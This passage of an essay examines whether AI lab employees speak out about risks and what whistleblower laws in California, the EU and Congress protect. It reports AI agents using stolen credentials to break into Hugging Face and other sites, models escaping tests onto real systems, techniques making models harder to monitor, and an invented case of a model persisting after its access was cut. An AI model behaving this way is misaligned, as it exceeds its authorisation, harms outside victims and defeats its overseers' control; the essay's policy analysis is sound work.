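Coxon both left and spoke out. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, whereas Joseph Rotblat had been ordered to hide his reason for leaving Los Alamos. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He argued that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

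Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He also described something close to moral rationalization, saying there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

Coxon's former colleagues reacted very differently from Woodruff's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as intended. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Anthropic's chief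 executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" while publishing a plan to continue.

A senior employee said in public that his company had no plan for preventing a catastrophe, and his chief executive largely agreed with the man who had resigned over it. Nothing like this happened at Livermore. But the chief executive's agreement also shows the limits of speaking out, because repeating a warning will not change much if the people in charge already accept it and think that competition prevents them from acting on it.

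### A petition that executives signed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff at several AI companies jointly warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These might include ways for countries to check that rivals had slowed down.

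The petition had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and later 1,171. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the petition did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Its signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed it.

An employee therefore risked little by signing. The number of signatures is good evidence that concern about the speed of AI research is common and respectable at these companies, but weak evidence that staff would say something their executives did not want to hear. The request also resembles the doctrine Wilson describes, since the signers could ask for a future means of restraint while continuing their present work.

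But the petition may have been useful because it was safe. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Someone who sees a thousand names on a list knows that others are worried too. The weapons scientists who thought their colleagues never worried about ethics lacked that knowledge.

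Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. He compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest test of whether staff could speak freely came from an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company revealed in July 2026. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of tests and reached real computer systems without authorisation. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

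OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the break-in. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at the company. Another researcher, Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Koch and two fellow campaigners write in their opinion piece that OpenAI did not reveal the attack until Hugging Face had announced the breach. They list later revelations about OpenAI's agents, including attacks on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and say the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

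A company can have good reasons to delay disclosure, such as fixing a security hole before other attackers learn of it. Still, outsiders, not employees, revealed some of these incidents. Many OpenAI employees had publicly signed a general warning about AI that same summer.

### The dismissals of 1 October

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

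OpenAI says the researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but it did not say what they were or connect them with METR or Hugging Face.

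Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied that they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

Each of them described a different dispute. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

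Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people could go on monitoring it. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes.

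The three also denied leaking material for an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique that could make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has the records but has not disclosed the alleged violations, perhaps to protect confidential information or the former employees' privacy. The researchers gave details, but they are defending their reputations. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share a document in good faith and still break a rule, particularly when managers are writing the rules during an emergency, and an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

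The letter says that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what was allowed. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, but it is plausible. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

In their letter, they wrote that OpenAI was "much more than a job for us" and that its mission had been central to their lives. They had argued for changes from inside and were still recommending improvements after losing their jobs. This fits Hirschman's idea of loyalty and counts against the idea that belonging to an admired group always keeps people quiet. Still, equally devoted colleagues may learn from the dismissals how much they could lose.

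### Researchers' bargaining power

Hirschman thought complaints work best when the people complaining could leave. AI companies have reason to fear losing their researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that they have great leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

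Researchers seem to have used this power successfully. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that the company's policy depends on what it sees in its technology. Political pressure had also grown after the summer's incidents, and sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had decided to shape rules they could no longer prevent.

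Weapons scientists had much less power of this kind, because so few other employers could use their skills. When Woodruff resigned his post, Livermore replaced him and the laser programme carried on.

Love of the work can weaken an insider's bargaining power, because a threat to leave is persuasive only if the person might carry it out. Executives can discount a complaint from a researcher who clearly could not bear to leave. The threat is easier to believe when the researcher could do the same work at a rival company.

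Some employees also have less leverage than others. A company that loses a leading capabilities researcher may fall behind its competitors, but losing someone who investigates its failures may not slow it down until the next failure. The three people OpenAI dismissed worked on safety. If AI agents take over more of the research, companies may need fewer people to stay ahead, so complaints from even the most sought-after researchers could carry less weight than they did in 2026.

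### Do these cases refute the claim that insiders stay silent?

People at frontier AI labs see the danger and talk about it in public, sometimes with their employer's approval. A few have given up shares or risked work they cared about deeply. The simplest form of the argument, that enthusiasm for the work stops everyone from noticing or mentioning the risk, is therefore wrong about the AI companies in 2026.

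But most of this public speech was about AI in general. Hubinger could say that humanity might die and keep his job, and a thousand people could sign a request for a way to slow down that their chief executives also signed. A more specific report, such as that a model failed a test or that agents have broken into somebody's website, gives a regulator or a victim something to act on, and it can embarrass the company or help a competitor. Employees who speak openly about extinction may therefore stay silent about a specific fault they have found.

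We can't tell from news coverage how common that silence is. Suppose 1,000 employees each know of a specific fault they think is serious, and 30 of them resign over it or tell an outsider. Newspapers would cover those 30 for months, and readers wouldn't know about the other 970. The coverage would look the same if only 30 people in the industry had found a serious fault and all of them had spoken. Coxon and David Robinson, who criticised OpenAI's culture after resigning, are well known because they spoke out.

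Employees may also stay silent for innocent reasons. They may have told a manager who fixed the problem, or decided on reflection that the fault was minor. A company could find out more by letting an outside body survey its staff anonymously. The surveyors would ask whether employees had kept a specific safety concern to themselves in the past year and why, how much they enjoyed their work, and whether they could afford to lose their income. If love of the work keeps people quiet, then among those who no longer need the salary, the ones who enjoy the job most should be the most likely to have withheld a concern. If they have spoken up more than the others, Hirschman's account of loyalty would explain their behaviour better.

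## What do whistleblower rules for AI labs protect?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who thinks an AI model is dangerous may have nothing illegal to report, because few laws limit how dangerous a model a company may build.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no general federal whistleblower law. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. For employees of private companies, federal protection usually depends on the type of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only legal violations. According to Sayidali and colleagues, if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government agency,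 it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The press reported on the agreements that May, and OpenAI backed down.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help them, because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Lab Safety Culture*).

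In a July complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for the documents in August. The company cancelled its non-disparagement terms that year.

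A company that cancels an agreement can no longer use it to threaten people who speak out, but it can still fire a current employee for speaking out. The rules that followed address both problems, mainly for people who report to managers or officials. The American rules do much less to protect people who warn the public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

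The law's main whistleblower protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone whose job is to make models more capable probably doesn't qualify. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

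A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of these ways:

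- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin argues that this standard is too high and too hard to prove. It is high, but employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows such a danger, not proof that a disaster would have happened.

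The threshold excludes many serious concerns. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she is right, concerns like hers would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

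Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Luskin points out that the text doesn't specify whether the attorney general is state or federal, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because an employer can usually find some other complaint about a person it wants to remove. A court can quickly order temporary relief, and it can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. But the law does not explicitly give employees a right to back pay or damages.

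Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 makes that law more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety policies. If a company promises in its policy to run a test and then skips it, any employee can report that as a breach of state law. Employees can safely report less when the policy is vaguer.

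### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. The directive has covered the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, only since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

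The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask them questions without learning who they are. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should report on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

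The AI Office's reporting tool is open to contractors, suppliers and many others whom SB 53's main protection doesn't cover. But according to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. A researcher in San Francisco with a California contract can send a report to the AI Office, but can't rely on the directive if the company finds out and dismisses them.

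The directive also mainly covers breaches of law, although it includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be breaching the law.

### Proposals in Congress

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, weak security that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act.

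An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. Employers could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the employee into private arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove its phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. But the bill softens this problem by requiring only that the employee reasonably believe the response was inadequate.

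They also object that the bill leaves out people who work for independent evaluators rather than for a lab, even though these people might find that a lab had reported its test results selectively. Definitions of who is covered also mattered when Congress protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary.

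Whistleblower rules may also fail to compensate employees for lost shares. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year and would soon have received $2 million in shares. If she wins her case after a year, double back pay comes to $800,000. She is still worse off unless she also recovers the shares, and courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has not yet earned outright.

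The bill went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in September. That bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

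Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a different draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. For three years, it would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that this would affect laws such as SB 53 most. If SB 53's whistleblower rules were blocked too, safety staff in California could lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law. But the draft would also create federal safety duties, and employees in every state could report a company that broke them.

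| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
| California's general law | In force | Employees generally | A breach of law |
| EU directive | In force for the AI Act since August | People with a work connection and a contract under EU law | A breach of the AI Act |
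| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, weak security, or a poor response to a danger |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal AI law |

### A researcher who knows of no breach

In an invented case, Lena works on making training runs faster at a large AI company in San Francisco. She notices that an unreleased model kept working on another computer after she cut off its access. She thinks it could escape the company's control and do billions of dollars of damage. Her manager adds a filter and continues the training. Lena doesn't know of any law or company policy that this breaks. She writes to California's attorney general, and the company fires her for it.

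The danger she reported is probably serious enough for SB 53, and she wrote to an official the law seems to allow. But the law probably doesn't cover her, because she works on speed. It would have protected a member of the safety team who sent the same letter. California's general whistleblower law doesn't clearly help her either, because she did not report a breach. If she had found that the company skipped a test promised in its published safety policy, she could have reported that as a breach.

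Lena might still sue under an older California rule against firing people for reasons that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this rule gives AI employees significant rights. But Lena would have to persuade a court of that after losing her job. A clear rule beforehand would be much more reassuring. She would have a better case in New York, where the whistleblower law is not limited to legal violations.

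If Lena worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, she could report anonymously to the AI Office. The directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the company was breaching the AI Act, for example by failing to reduce a serious risk. But the Act mostly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it would be harder for her to make that case about an unreleased model.

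The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her job, and could protect her letter to a federal official if she reasonably believed that the filter was an inadequate response. But it might not protect her first warning to her manager, because nobody else knew about the danger then and the company had not yet failed to respond to it. This gap is a strong reason to remove the phrase that Gitau and colleagues dislike. The Great American AI Act would not help her unless she reported a breach of federal AI law.

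None of these American rules would protect Lena if she took her story to a newspaper. The EU directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when officials have failed to act on a report or the public faces an imminent danger.

### The risk of leaks

Companies have good reasons to control what employees pass on. A report about Lena's model might explain how it got around its restrictions, which could help someone else build a model that does the same. It might describe an unfixed security hole, or reveal a training method that a rival or a foreign government would like to copy. An employee acting in good faith can misjudge which details are safe to share. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, though the researchers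 dispute this.

Protected channels reduce this risk by limiting who receives a report. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and its officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other parts of government. The AI Office encrypts reports and restricts which of its staff can read them. The federal bill is looser because it would let an employee report to any member of Congress, and some of the 535 offices will be better than others at protecting technical secrets.

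Whistleblowing can also prevent leaks. The federal bill specifically protects people who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. A company may be slow to admit such weaknesses to its customers.

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure too, if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Public disclosure raises the strongest worry about leaks, because nobody can take back information once it is public. But without this protection, an employee whom officials ignore has no safe next step. Congress could reduce the risk by protecting someone who tells the public that a model escaped, but not someone who publishes how it escaped.

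### What the law cannot do

A company can obey all these rules and still ignore a warning. In October 2026, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Under SB 53, a covered employee who used the anonymous channel would be entitled to monthly updates on such a warning, but the executives would not have to agree with it.

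Anonymity also protects people less on small teams. If a report describes a test result that only six people saw, their manager can start by suspecting those six. Leaving out the details would hide the author better but give investigators less to check.

A court can reinstate an employee, but it can't make colleagues trust them or share their best ideas. Roy Woodruff kept a job at Livermore after his dispute over the X-ray laser, but he lost his central place in the lab's work. An employer can keep someone away from interesting problems and good colleagues in ways that are hard to prove in court.

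Legal protection doesn't help researchers report a danger they never suspected. Suppose 100 researchers see the same strange test result. Twenty recognise it as a possible danger, and five report it. A law that removed all fear of dismissal could raise reports from five to 20. The other 80 would still say nothing, perhaps because they were too absorbed in getting the model to work to ask what the result meant. SB 53 requires companies to notify employees of their right to report dangers, which might prompt a few people to look again. But companies only have to notify covered employees, whose jobs already include dealing with such risks.
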